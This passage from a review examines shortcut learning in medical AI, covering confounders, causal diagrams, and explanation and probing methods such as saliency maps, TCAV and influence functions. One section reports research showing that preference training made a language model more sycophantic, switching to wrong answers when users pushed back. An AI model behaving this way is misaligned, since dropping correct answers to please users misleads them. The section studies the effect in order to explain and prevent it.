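*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* illustrates this with a brain-imaging experiment. Participants watch for a stimulus and press a button, and a trial succeeds only if the stimulus was visible enough and the participant pressed in time. A researcher wants to predict from brain activity whether the stimulus was visible. Success is related to both visibility and brain activity, so it looks like a confounder, and the researcher adjusts for it. The model then starts to rely on the motor cortex, which controls movement and has no relevant connection to how visible the stimulus was.

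For example, suppose there are 400 trials. The stimulus is visible in half of them and the participant presses in time in half, independently, so each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. Across all 400 trials, the stimulus is visible in 50% of those with a timely press and 50% of those without one, so motor activity does not help predict visibility.

In the 300 failed trials, the stimulus was never visible when the participant pressed in time, because the trial would then have succeeded. When the participant didn't press in time, the stimulus was visible in half of the trials. Among failed trials, motor activity therefore becomes evidence that the stimulus was not visible. Subtracting the linear effect of success from the motor signal similarly changes the signal's correlation with visibility from 0 to −0.41.

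Success would have the same correlations if it really were a confounder, so deciding whether to adjust for a variable requires knowing whether it came before the others and what influenced it. Age comes before both a brain scan and a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, so it can't be a common effect of the two. Hospital admission, a biopsy or an urgent scan usually comes after the disease begins and often has several causes.

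This complicates the hip fracture result, in which the model's performance fell to chance once Badgeley and colleagues had matched patients on hospital process as well as personal details. One of the matching variables was whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, which a doctor may do for a broken hip or for another painful injury. The matched patients without a fracture may therefore have had more of these other injuries than hip patients usually do. If those injuries make an X-ray look more like one of a fracture, part of the fall to 0.52 came from the matching itself.

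## How well does causal structure predict which features a model will use?

Most of the shortcuts described so far fit a causal diagram well, but researchers often drew the diagram only after the model had failed. Such a fit doesn't show that the theory can predict new shortcuts. The table shows whether researchers suspected each of the main shortcuts beforehand, and what exposed it.

| Shortcut and task | Causal structure | Foreseen or explained afterwards | What exposed it |
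|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | The disease leads to the treatment | Afterwards, though later studies looked for it | A radiologist reviewing the model's errors |
| Asthma, death from pneumonia | Asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths | Afterwards | Doctors reading the model's rules |
| Hospital, pneumonia | Referral and labelling differ between hospitals | Suspected, then tested | Metadata and an outside test set |
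| Scanner and urgency, hip fracture | A fall causes both the fracture and the urgent order | Suspected, then tested | Metadata |
| Country, breast cancer | Curators collected far more cancers from one country | Unclear | Metadata: scores within each country |
| Missing view marker, breast cancer | Unknown | Not foreseen, still unexplained | A network trained on images without the breast |
| Ink or ruler, melanoma | A suspicious mole leads the doctor to mark or measure it | Rulers afterwards, ink suspected and tested | Researchers noticing odd scores, then paired images |
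| Symptoms, COVID-19 from voices | Infection and symptoms both affect who enrols | Suspected, then tested | Metadata on symptoms |
| Source of the image, COVID-19 from X-rays | Curators took positive and negative cases from different datasets | Afterwards | Outside test sets and explanation tools |

Coppock and colleagues came closest to a real forecast, but they tested only one suspicion. No study in the table listed every feature with an open path to the label, then trained a model and counted how many of those features it used.

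Without such a count, hindsight makes diagrams look better than they are. Suppose a diagram of a hospital's workflow lists 20 features, and a model uses two of them. Someone writing about the two failures would report that the diagram explained both, although 18 of its 20 warnings were false alarms. Some real false alarms are known. The department at Mount Sinai had an open path to pneumonia but barely helped predict it, and the Australian hip fracture model did just as well on matched patients. The missing view markers are a known shortcut that a diagram failed to list. But nobody can calculate a success rate from cases that mostly came to light because something went wrong.

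Researchers in other areas also tend to look for shortcuts only after a model has learned them. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers in the first stage of their study and found very few that used causal theory to say what makes a correlation spurious. They write that researchers typically investigate the problem only once a test set has exposed it. In medical statistics, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, found only 18 papers on how to build clinical prediction models that keep working in new populations. One, by Bellamy and colleagues, defined shortcuts with causal diagrams. According to the review, developers rarely use such methods.

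### What a diagram leaves open

Predicting a shortcut involves three separate claims: an open path connects the feature to the label, the model uses the feature, and the model relies on it to a particular degree. A causal diagram provides the first claim, which researchers can check against hospital records. If the diagram has an open path between portable scanners and pneumonia, pneumonia should be more common among patients X-rayed with a portable scanner.

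The second claim depends on the model as well as the data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared two kinds of classifier trained on the same images. An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the classes. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like as a whole, then picks the class that best accounts for a new image. On all five datasets tested, the generative classifiers were more accurate in the worst group or on data from a new setting. Each dataset has a single causal diagram, so a forecast based on it would be the same for both kinds of classifier.

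Research on which features networks learn first helps predict which shortcuts they will use, but it does not provide a simple rule. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that networks tend to learn a shortcut when it is simpler or less noisy than the relevant feature. This agrees with the experiments by Hermann and colleagues on large and small shapes. But the survey also cites cases in which networks learned a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the relevant feature. Very large models are especially prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the few training examples for which the shortcut fails.

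A feature that a network has detected may not affect its answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using photographs of land birds and water birds. In their training set, every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. After ordinary training, a network was right only 52% of the time in its worst group, about the same as guessing. When they added a penalty for relying on the background, the figure rose to at least 93%. In some versions of the retrained network, a simple detector could still read the background from the network's internal activations almost perfectly, even though the classification no longer depended on it.

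The third claim is about how much a model relies on a feature, and the diagram is almost no help in predicting this. Fel and colleagues also trained a classifier on chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Its worst-group accuracy was 33%, compared with 56% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. The drain therefore accounts for about 23 percentage points of error, while the other 44 remain even when the drain is not a useful clue. These figures are rough because each group had only 25 test patients. Even so, a clinician could not have worked out either number just from knowing that doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains.

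The forecast would improve if we measured how well a network can detect the feature and how well the feature alone predicts the label. Together, these simple measurements would have identified the hospital, not the department, as the dangerous feature in the study by Zech and colleagues. They don't require an explanation tool, but someone has to think of measuring the hospital and the department.

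### Race in an X-ray

Sometimes nobody would think to measure a feature because nobody can see it. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists cannot do. The networks achieved an AUROC above 0.9 on chest X-rays from other hospitals. Differences in patients' body mass index or diseases explained little of this performance, and the networks could still recognise race in heavily degraded images.

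An epidemiologist could easily have drawn part of this diagram. In the United States, race affects access to care, and so how advanced a disease is when a doctor first sees it. Race can also affect what doctors write in the record. But no expert would have drawn an arrow from race to the pixels of a chest X-ray. Someone working through the four conditions for a harmful shortcut would have accepted the first, an open path, but then ruled race out because the image seemed to contain no information about it.

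A developer who has records of a feature can avoid that mistake by training a network to predict the feature from the images, which is a better test of whether it leaves a trace than asking a radiologist. Even if the network predicts race accurately, a diagnostic model may not use it, just as the bird classifier could encode the background without relying on it. The test also can't help with a feature that nobody has recorded or named.

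### Do causal features work better in new places?

The strongest evidence against using causal structure to choose features comes from tabular data about people. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, assembled 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task's data had a natural division, such as by region or year, so they could train a model on one part and test it on another. Using published research, they sorted the inputs by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, the clear causes included education and past smoking. They classed obesity as only arguably a cause, because diabetes and its treatment can also change weight, and high blood pressure as an effect.

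If causal relations are more stable than other associations, models that use only causes should hold up better in the new setting, but they did not in any of the 16 tasks. Models with all the available features were the most accurate in both the original and new settings, within the margin of error. Models with the broader set of arguable causes came next, and those with only the clear causes came last. In seven tasks, these did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

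Accuracy also tended to fall less between settings when the model had every feature. The one exception was hospital mortality, where accuracy fell less with only the clear causes, because that model always gave the same answer. In all five tasks that had effects of the outcome among their features, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting. This is surprising because, in two of those tasks, the effects alone predicted the outcome extremely badly in the new setting.

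One objection is that the sets of causes were often tiny. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as clear causes, so the comparison partly measures how much information the model received. For each task, they also trained models on 500 random subsets of the features, and almost none did significantly better than the model trained on all of them. The few exceptions all came from a task about students' answers and left out the skill being tested, which is surely a cause of answering correctly. But a random subset is unlikely to remove only the harmful features.

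A more basic objection is that the theory of shortcuts does not limit models to using causes. Cloudy lungs are an effect of COVID-19, and a model should use them because that path is conserved. High blood pressure may predict diabetes equally well in every group. Nastl and Hardt did not remove features according to whether their paths would change, so their result is evidence against the cruder rule of using only causes. It is still a reason not to delete every feature that looks non-causal.

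Non-causal features may help by making up for missing information. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the success of models that use all features to hidden confounding. For example, if a survey doesn't record someone's inherited risk of diabetes, their blood pressure may provide some information about it. A model given only the recorded causes can't use that information.

The result may also not hold in settings that change more drastically. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, models that used only causal features did best only when the shift was strong. They name two real tasks where causal methods might help, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. This is the asthma problem, since patients outside hospital would no longer get the treatment that protected them. Their data also came as tables of named variables such as age and education, with nothing like the watermark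 or chest drain that an image model can find on its own.

At least one study of tabular data disagrees with theirs. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that builds new features using an approximate causal structure. Under artificial shifts, its drop in performance was a quarter to a third as large as that of methods guided by correlations. Those shifts left the causal relations intact by design, which favours a causal method. But it also kept 91% to 95% of its performance on real census data from other states or a later year. In two of those three tests, one of the correlation-based methods did worse than a model with no added features.

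### How large the change has to be

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these results with a simplified example about skin cancer. A model predicts a quantity Y from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks the same in the original and new populations, while the other is shifted by an amount t in the new population, for instance because skin tones differ there.

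In this example, the two causes together, the stable symptom and the shifting symptom are equally reliable evidence about Y. A model trained on all of them gives each a weight of one third. If the shifting symptom moves by t, the prediction moves by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the average squared error:

error with all features = 1/3 + t²/9

Leaving out the shifting symptom gives a constant error of 1/2, and using only the causes gives a constant error of 1. Here t is in standard deviations of the symptom's noise.

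| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

With a small shift, the model with all features does best and the one with only causes does worst, which is the order Nastl and Hardt found. Removing the shifting symptom helps once t exceeds about 1.2. Using only the causes is never the best choice, and it beats using all features only when t exceeds about 2.4. A developer could use a diagram to correctly identify the shifting symptom in every row of the table, but not to determine which row applies.

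Some labelled cases from the new population can show which of the two models to use there. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed to choose between them reliably is inversely proportional to the difference in their errors, and that no method can do fundamentally better. Apart from a fixed minimum, distinguishing the model with all features from the one without the shifting symptom takes about 15 times as many cases at t = 1 as at t = 3. Large shifts, which do the most damage, are therefore the easiest to detect. These proofs cover linear models with a known list of features, so they do not apply directly to a neural network trained on X-rays.

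### Which model wrote the reply?

In one case outside medicine, knowing where the data came from was more informative than reading them. The case involved sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Developers often train language models on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". This preference training makes the model more likely to write replies like the chosen one and less likely to write ones like the rejected one.

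*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines preference training in OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

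Someone who checked the training data would have had no warning of the model's sycophancy and would have expected training to reduce it. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in to a mistaken user in any of them. An automated judge found that the chosen replies agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen reply about 10% of the time. In a separate check by Fel and colleagues, a judge labelled less than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and flagged more of the rejected replies than the chosen ones.

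The way the pairs were made suggests a different forecast. In nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Authorship therefore determined the label in these pairs, and it also influenced the rest of the text's traits. In a causal diagram, authorship is a common cause of the label and those traits, so any trait that distinguishes the two models has an open path to "chosen". Sycophancy was one such trait, since on the same test Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%.

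If authorship is the common cause, swapping the labels should reverse the effect. When Blank and colleagues tested this on the pairs by these two authors, the model gave in more than a third of the time after training on the original labels, but only 0.6% of the time after training on swapped labels, far less than before preference training. Mixing the authors should weaken the effect, and it did. The rate rose only to 21% when another model had picked the pairs from the work of 23 models.

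If sycophancy is spread thinly across everything an author writes, removing suspicious examples should achieve little. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible for it, and sycophancy did not fall. Training on only 10,000 random pairs hardly raised it, while 75,000 were enough to produce the full effect.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three datasets of human choices. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Reading the data can therefore detect a preference for agreement, but it detected none in the OLMo 3 pairs, which makes authorship the better explanation there.

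It is harder to say which trait of the author models mattered. Blank and colleagues trained models on pairs from many combinations of authors. The more sycophantic the chosen author was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be, and this ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. But larger models are often more sycophantic, so the authors' size could explain part of this relationship.

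The published results for 16 combinations allow a rough comparison of two rules. One predicts that sycophancy will rise if the chosen author is the more sycophantic of the two, and the other that it will rise if the chosen author is the larger. Each gets the direction right 14 times, although a few of the changes are tiny. They disagree about two pairs of authors:

| Chosen author | Rejected author | More sycophantic author | Trained model gives in (12.5% before) |
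|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B, slightly | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, slightly | 24.5% |

The OLMo 2 results support a rule based on the authoring model's sycophancy, while the Qwen results support one based on its size or something correlated with size. Authorship is the common cause under either rule. A causal diagram would have included authorship, but it would not have singled out sycophancy from the many other differences between a strong and a weak model.

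The rise in sycophancy also depends on the test. When the user named a specific wrong answer instead of just objecting, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% afterwards, so the rate had little room to rise. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured OLMo 3 and two other open models on three other tests of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four rises were in OLMo 3, which fits the authorship explanation, but most of its sycophancy on these tests was present before preference training.

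Blank and colleagues worked out this explanation after seeing the rise, so it is not a forecast either. A developer could easily turn it into one for the next dataset by giving both models the sycophancy test before they write any replies. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the more than twentyfold difference in results would have been a clear warning. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, a developer using the same test would have predicted a slight fall in sycophancy, but the rate nearly doubled.

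## Can explanation methods reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Explanation methods might expose a shortcut that no clinician would have listed, because they start from the trained model, whereas a causal diagram includes only the features that someone thought of. These methods are meant to show which parts of an image, which concepts or which training examples the model's answers depend on.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the source

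One of the best-known successes involves the early COVID-19 models whose positive and negative X-rays came from different datasets. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained several networks on a dataset built the same way as those in published papers. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same dataset. Their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the researchers' own computer science department.

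The team then used two tools to look for the cause. The first, saliency maps, colour each part of an image by how much it influenced the score. They highlighted the tokens that mark left and right, the corners of the image and the patient's diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. The second tool, generative adversarial networks, can redraw an X-ray from one class to resemble the other, as DiffChest does. Overall, the models relied on features specific to each dataset, such as text markers and the patient's position.

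DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut before they examined the models. COVID-19 was so new that developers had few images to choose from, and a network trained on such a dataset only had to recognise the source of each image to predict its label. The researchers call this worst-case confounding. A causal diagram would have predicted that the networks would use some mark of the source, and the saliency maps showed which marks they used.

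The outside test also exposed a problem the researchers had not expected. They trained models on a second dataset, which seemed less prone to confounding because its images came from a single region, but accuracy on outside images dropped in the same way. Janizek warned that a model can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many.

*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) reports that heat maps also drew attention to a shortcut in one melanoma classifier. Several maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. But most of the maps in the study had no clear clinical meaning, and the paper warns that checking a large test set by eye would probably be impractical.

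### Three kinds of explanation

Saliency maps are one kind of attribution method, a technique that marks which parts of an input influenced a model's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Other methods, such as SHAP, hide patches of the image and measure how the score changes. Each method produces a heat map for one image and one class.

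Concept activation tests a concept that the user supplies. To test for a hospital tag, the user collects one set of images with the tag and one without, runs both through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier defines a direction in the network's internal space that represents the tag. A method called TCAV then measures whether moving an image's activations in that direction would raise the score for a class.

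Influence functions rank the training images by their estimated effect on the model's error on one test image. A training image's effect is how much that error would change if training had given the image slightly more weight. The estimate compares the parameter changes that would reduce the error on each of the two images, after adjusting for how sensitive the training error is to each change. If the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray all have tags, the model may be relying on the tag.

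### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all three kinds of explanation method on shortcuts they had planted. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of development, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task, they chose one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands, and added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to its training images.

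Planting an artefact doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so they took artefact-free images that the model had not assigned to the chosen class, added the artefact and counted how often the model switched to that class. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time. A sound model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class.

They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods for the hospital tag.

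| Images | Faulty model, tagged image: match with a map marking only the tag | Sound model, tagged image: match with the same map | Untagged image: match between faulty and sound models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.35–0.75 |
| Knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.39–0.64 |

When an image contained the tag and the model used it, the heat maps usually marked the tag. But they also marked it for models that ignored it, and on the dog photographs they did so about as strongly as for models that used it. A marked tag is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on it. The maps were poor at showing reliance on the blurred background, where their match with the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

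The last column gives results for a simulated user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. Their results don't clearly support that conclusion, because three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on their scale and means that the maps of faulty and sound models did differ. But the maps of two sound models might differ as much, and a user with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

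TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms about sound models. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only concepts that a radiologist would consider in a hand X-ray, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the faulty models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from a sound model's. A related method, which finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

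When the model was faulty, influence functions ranked more tagged training images among the most influential for a tagged test image. However, a common check on such rankings was misleading. It measures the share of the most influential training images that belong to the test image's class, and a high share is supposed to be a good sign. Because every tagged training image belonged to one class, relying on the tag could raise that share, and a user might trust the faulty model more.

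### Why an untagged image doesn't reveal the tag

A simplified network shows why looking at untagged images may not help. Suppose its score for "pre-puberty" is:

score = 2 × bone signal + 10 × max(0, m − 0.8)

Here m measures how well the corner of the image matches the letters of the tag, from 0 to 1. If the tag is present, m is 1 and the tag adds 2 points to the score. If the corner is empty, m might be 0.1, and the tag part of the score is zero. Brightening one pixel might raise m to 0.11, but the tag part stays at zero, so the gradient there is zero. Hiding the empty corner, as SHAP does, doesn't change the score either.

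On an untagged image, this network gives exactly the same score as one that uses only the bones, and both produce the same heat map. The map correctly explains that score, since the network is not using a tag on that image, but it doesn't describe what the network would do with a different image.

A real network can also use the absence of an artefact, such as a chest drain, as evidence. A saliency map could show this only by marking a place where there is nothing to see, and few users would understand why.

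Whether this matters depends on how common the artefact is. In the COVID-19 data, marks of the source were so common that almost any sample of maps could show them. If only 1 image in 100 has a particular tag, someone who looks at 50 random maps has a 39% chance of seeing at least one tagged image (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). They must then recognise that the highlighted tag is a problem and not a false alarm.

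### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants about possible false signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
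|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw any of the explanations rated the faulty model 3, the middle of the scale, which was one point lower than the rating from those who saw only predictions. The explanations seem to have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. People who saw influential training images were just as cautious about the sound model. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model.

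The participants were judging a dog classifier, and about half had little or no familiarity with machine learning. The study is therefore weak evidence of how radiologists would do with X-rays, where an expert might find a highlighted corner more suspicious. But *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had a similar result. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The heat maps closely matched the backgrounds, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 on one measure, yet users still did not convincingly reject the model.

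### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people don't notice it. They objected that the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. In one toy test, heat maps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, while ideal maps scored 1.

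Their alternative replaces the user with a second classifier. The images were computer-generated shapes, and the planted artefacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so 0.5 means that the explanations gave it no usable information.

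| Method | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, clean images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

The clean images had no artefact and belonged to classes in which the researchers had not planted one. A perfect explanation of such an image should show only the shape, whichever model it came from. Cardozo and colleagues built an idealised heat map like this, and the classifier did no better than chance with it on clean images. But with real heat maps of the 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time.

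The classifier must therefore have used something other than a highlighted artefact. Cardozo and colleagues raise the possibility that learning a shortcut changes how a network extracts features even for unrelated classes. If so, a faulty model's maps may differ slightly everywhere. The simplified network above leaves this out, because its bone signal is the same with or without the shortcut.

This shows that the information exists, but not that a person could use it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in the 3D heat maps that would have helped a human observer. The classifier also learned from 140 models already labelled as faulty or sound for the same artefact, which an auditor would not have. The people who trained the classifier knew about the artefact, even though the imagined user did not. To use this method on a chest X-ray model, a hospital would first have to suspect a particular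 artefact so that it could plant that artefact in its practice models.

### Chest X-rays with a known artefact

Some attribution methods are better than others at marking a shortcut in an image. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, compared six methods on models trained to detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive training X-rays. The AUROC on test images with the same artefact rose with that share and came close to 1 when every positive training image had the artefact.

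The researchers scored each method on images where adding the artefact had changed the prediction. They counted how many of the artefact's pixels were among the 10% the map marked as most important, and checked whether the map changed when the artefact did. SHAP did best among the methods that can explain any existing model. It did extremely well with the small tag but had trouble with the bright lines, probably because the patches it hides are more likely to cover a small tag completely.

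Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, marked the artefact about equally whether or not the model used it. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues, who found that it was both the best method at marking a known tag and the most prone to false alarms.

The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. However, they knew where each artefact was and scored the maps only on images where adding it had changed the prediction. They did not test whether people could find an artefact they had not been told about, and they describe such experiments as the ultimate test.

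Attri-Net may make unsuspected shortcuts easier to discover, because it can also summarise what it has learned about a disease in a single image. In *Attri-Net* (2024), the researchers added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with cardiomegaly, and it was clearly readable in the summary for that disease. A user could find that odd without already suspecting a shortcut. The tag also appeared faintly in the summary for oedema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had linked it only to cardiomegaly. The two conditions often occur together, so the tag was correlated with oedema too. A summary like this is probably less useful for an artefact whose position varies between X-rays, such as a chest drain, or for one with no shape, such as blur.

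### Searching many maps at once

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts thousands of heat maps, too many for a person to look through, into groups of similar maps that a user can examine. It has revealed at least one shortcut that nobody had named beforehand, in an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few training images depart from the usual pairing of artefact and label. Both problems are likely in small medical datasets.

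A person still has to decide what a group of maps means. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use software to pick out unusual explanations, which developers and medical experts then check. Once an expert recognises an artefact, such as a plaster in photographs of skin, the software learns a concept direction for it from a few examples. It then ranks the remaining images by how strongly they match that direction, which helps the expert find more. They used this approach to identify natural and planted artefacts in four medical datasets. It reduces the work of labelling an artefact but depends on an expert recognising the artefact first.

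In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) deal with features that people can't see by comparing models with each other. In one test, they trained a network to detect fluid around the lung on a set where nearly all the women and almost none of the men had it. They trained a second network to predict sex and a third to detect the fluid from balanced data. For each network, they ranked the regions of the X-ray by their typical importance across the test set.

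After the researchers accounted for the balanced network's ranking, the biased network's ranking still correlated strongly with the sex predictor's (0.76 to 0.92). The correlation moved towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. A linear probe was much less informative, since it could recover sex about equally well from the biased and the balanced networks. Comparing rankings doesn't require anyone to see the shortcut, but someone has to suspect that the network uses sex and have a record of each patient's sex.

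### What the user has to supply

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone using a heat map to choose images that contain the suspected artefact and to explain the class it points to. Concept activation needs example images of the artefact as well as the class, and influence functions need a test image that contains the artefact. A list of suspected artefacts from a causal diagram can provide this information. For the chest drain, the auditor would know to collect X-rays with drains and to explain the score for a collapsed lung. Hospital records could help the auditor find similar sets of images for portable scanners or urgent orders.

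*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends starting with clinical knowledge in this way. Under its checklist, experts should flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may occur with it because of workflow, equipment or local habits. Developers should then change those variables in a controlled way and check whether the predictions change.

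That last step doesn't require an explanation method. Adebayo and colleagues themselves identified the faulty models by adding the artefact and checking how the predictions changed, and Winkler and colleagues tested surgical ink with paired images of the same moles. When an auditor can add or remove a suspected artefact, doing so gives stronger evidence than a heat map, which may highlight a tag that the model doesn't use. A heat map is more useful when the auditor suspects something as broad as "the hospital" and needs to know which signs of the hospital the model uses.

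Some possible shortcuts, such as an image's overall sharpness or contrast, have no location that a saliency map could mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test whether one such property can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset. The tests found shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but in neither property in three collections curated by medical professionals. A causal diagram that included the source of each image would have given researchers a reason to run these tests, but they would still have had to think of sharpness and contrast.

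## Do tools that read a model's internal features do better?

Most of the tests with planted signals succeeded only when the auditor already suspected the artefact. A tool that reads a network's internal numbers might avoid this problem by listing what the network has learned before anyone suspects a particular artefact. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe searches these activations for one property that a researcher chooses. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into thousands of features that people can try to name.

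### What a probe can show

To build a probe for chest drains, a researcher runs X-rays with and without drains through a trained network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on those activations, leaving the network itself unchanged:

probability of a drain = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new images, the layer contains information about drains that a weighted sum can extract. If it does badly, the information may be missing or present in a more complicated form. A more powerful probe might find it, but the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the concern that such a probe can infer features the network doesn't use.

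Linear probes have a similar weakness. Suppose a layer holds just two numbers, a lung signal and a drain signal that is 1 if there is a drain and 0 if not. One model's score for a collapsed lung is 3 × lung, and another's is 3 × lung + 2 × drain. A probe detects drains perfectly in both models, although only the second uses them. To tell the models apart, someone has to change the drain signal from 1 to 0, which leaves the first model's score the same and lowers the second's by 2.

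*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed the problem in language models. The researchers trained models on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property about as well as they did from models trained on ordinary data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, repeats the warning, noting that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never read.

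### A component that looks at the text in the corner

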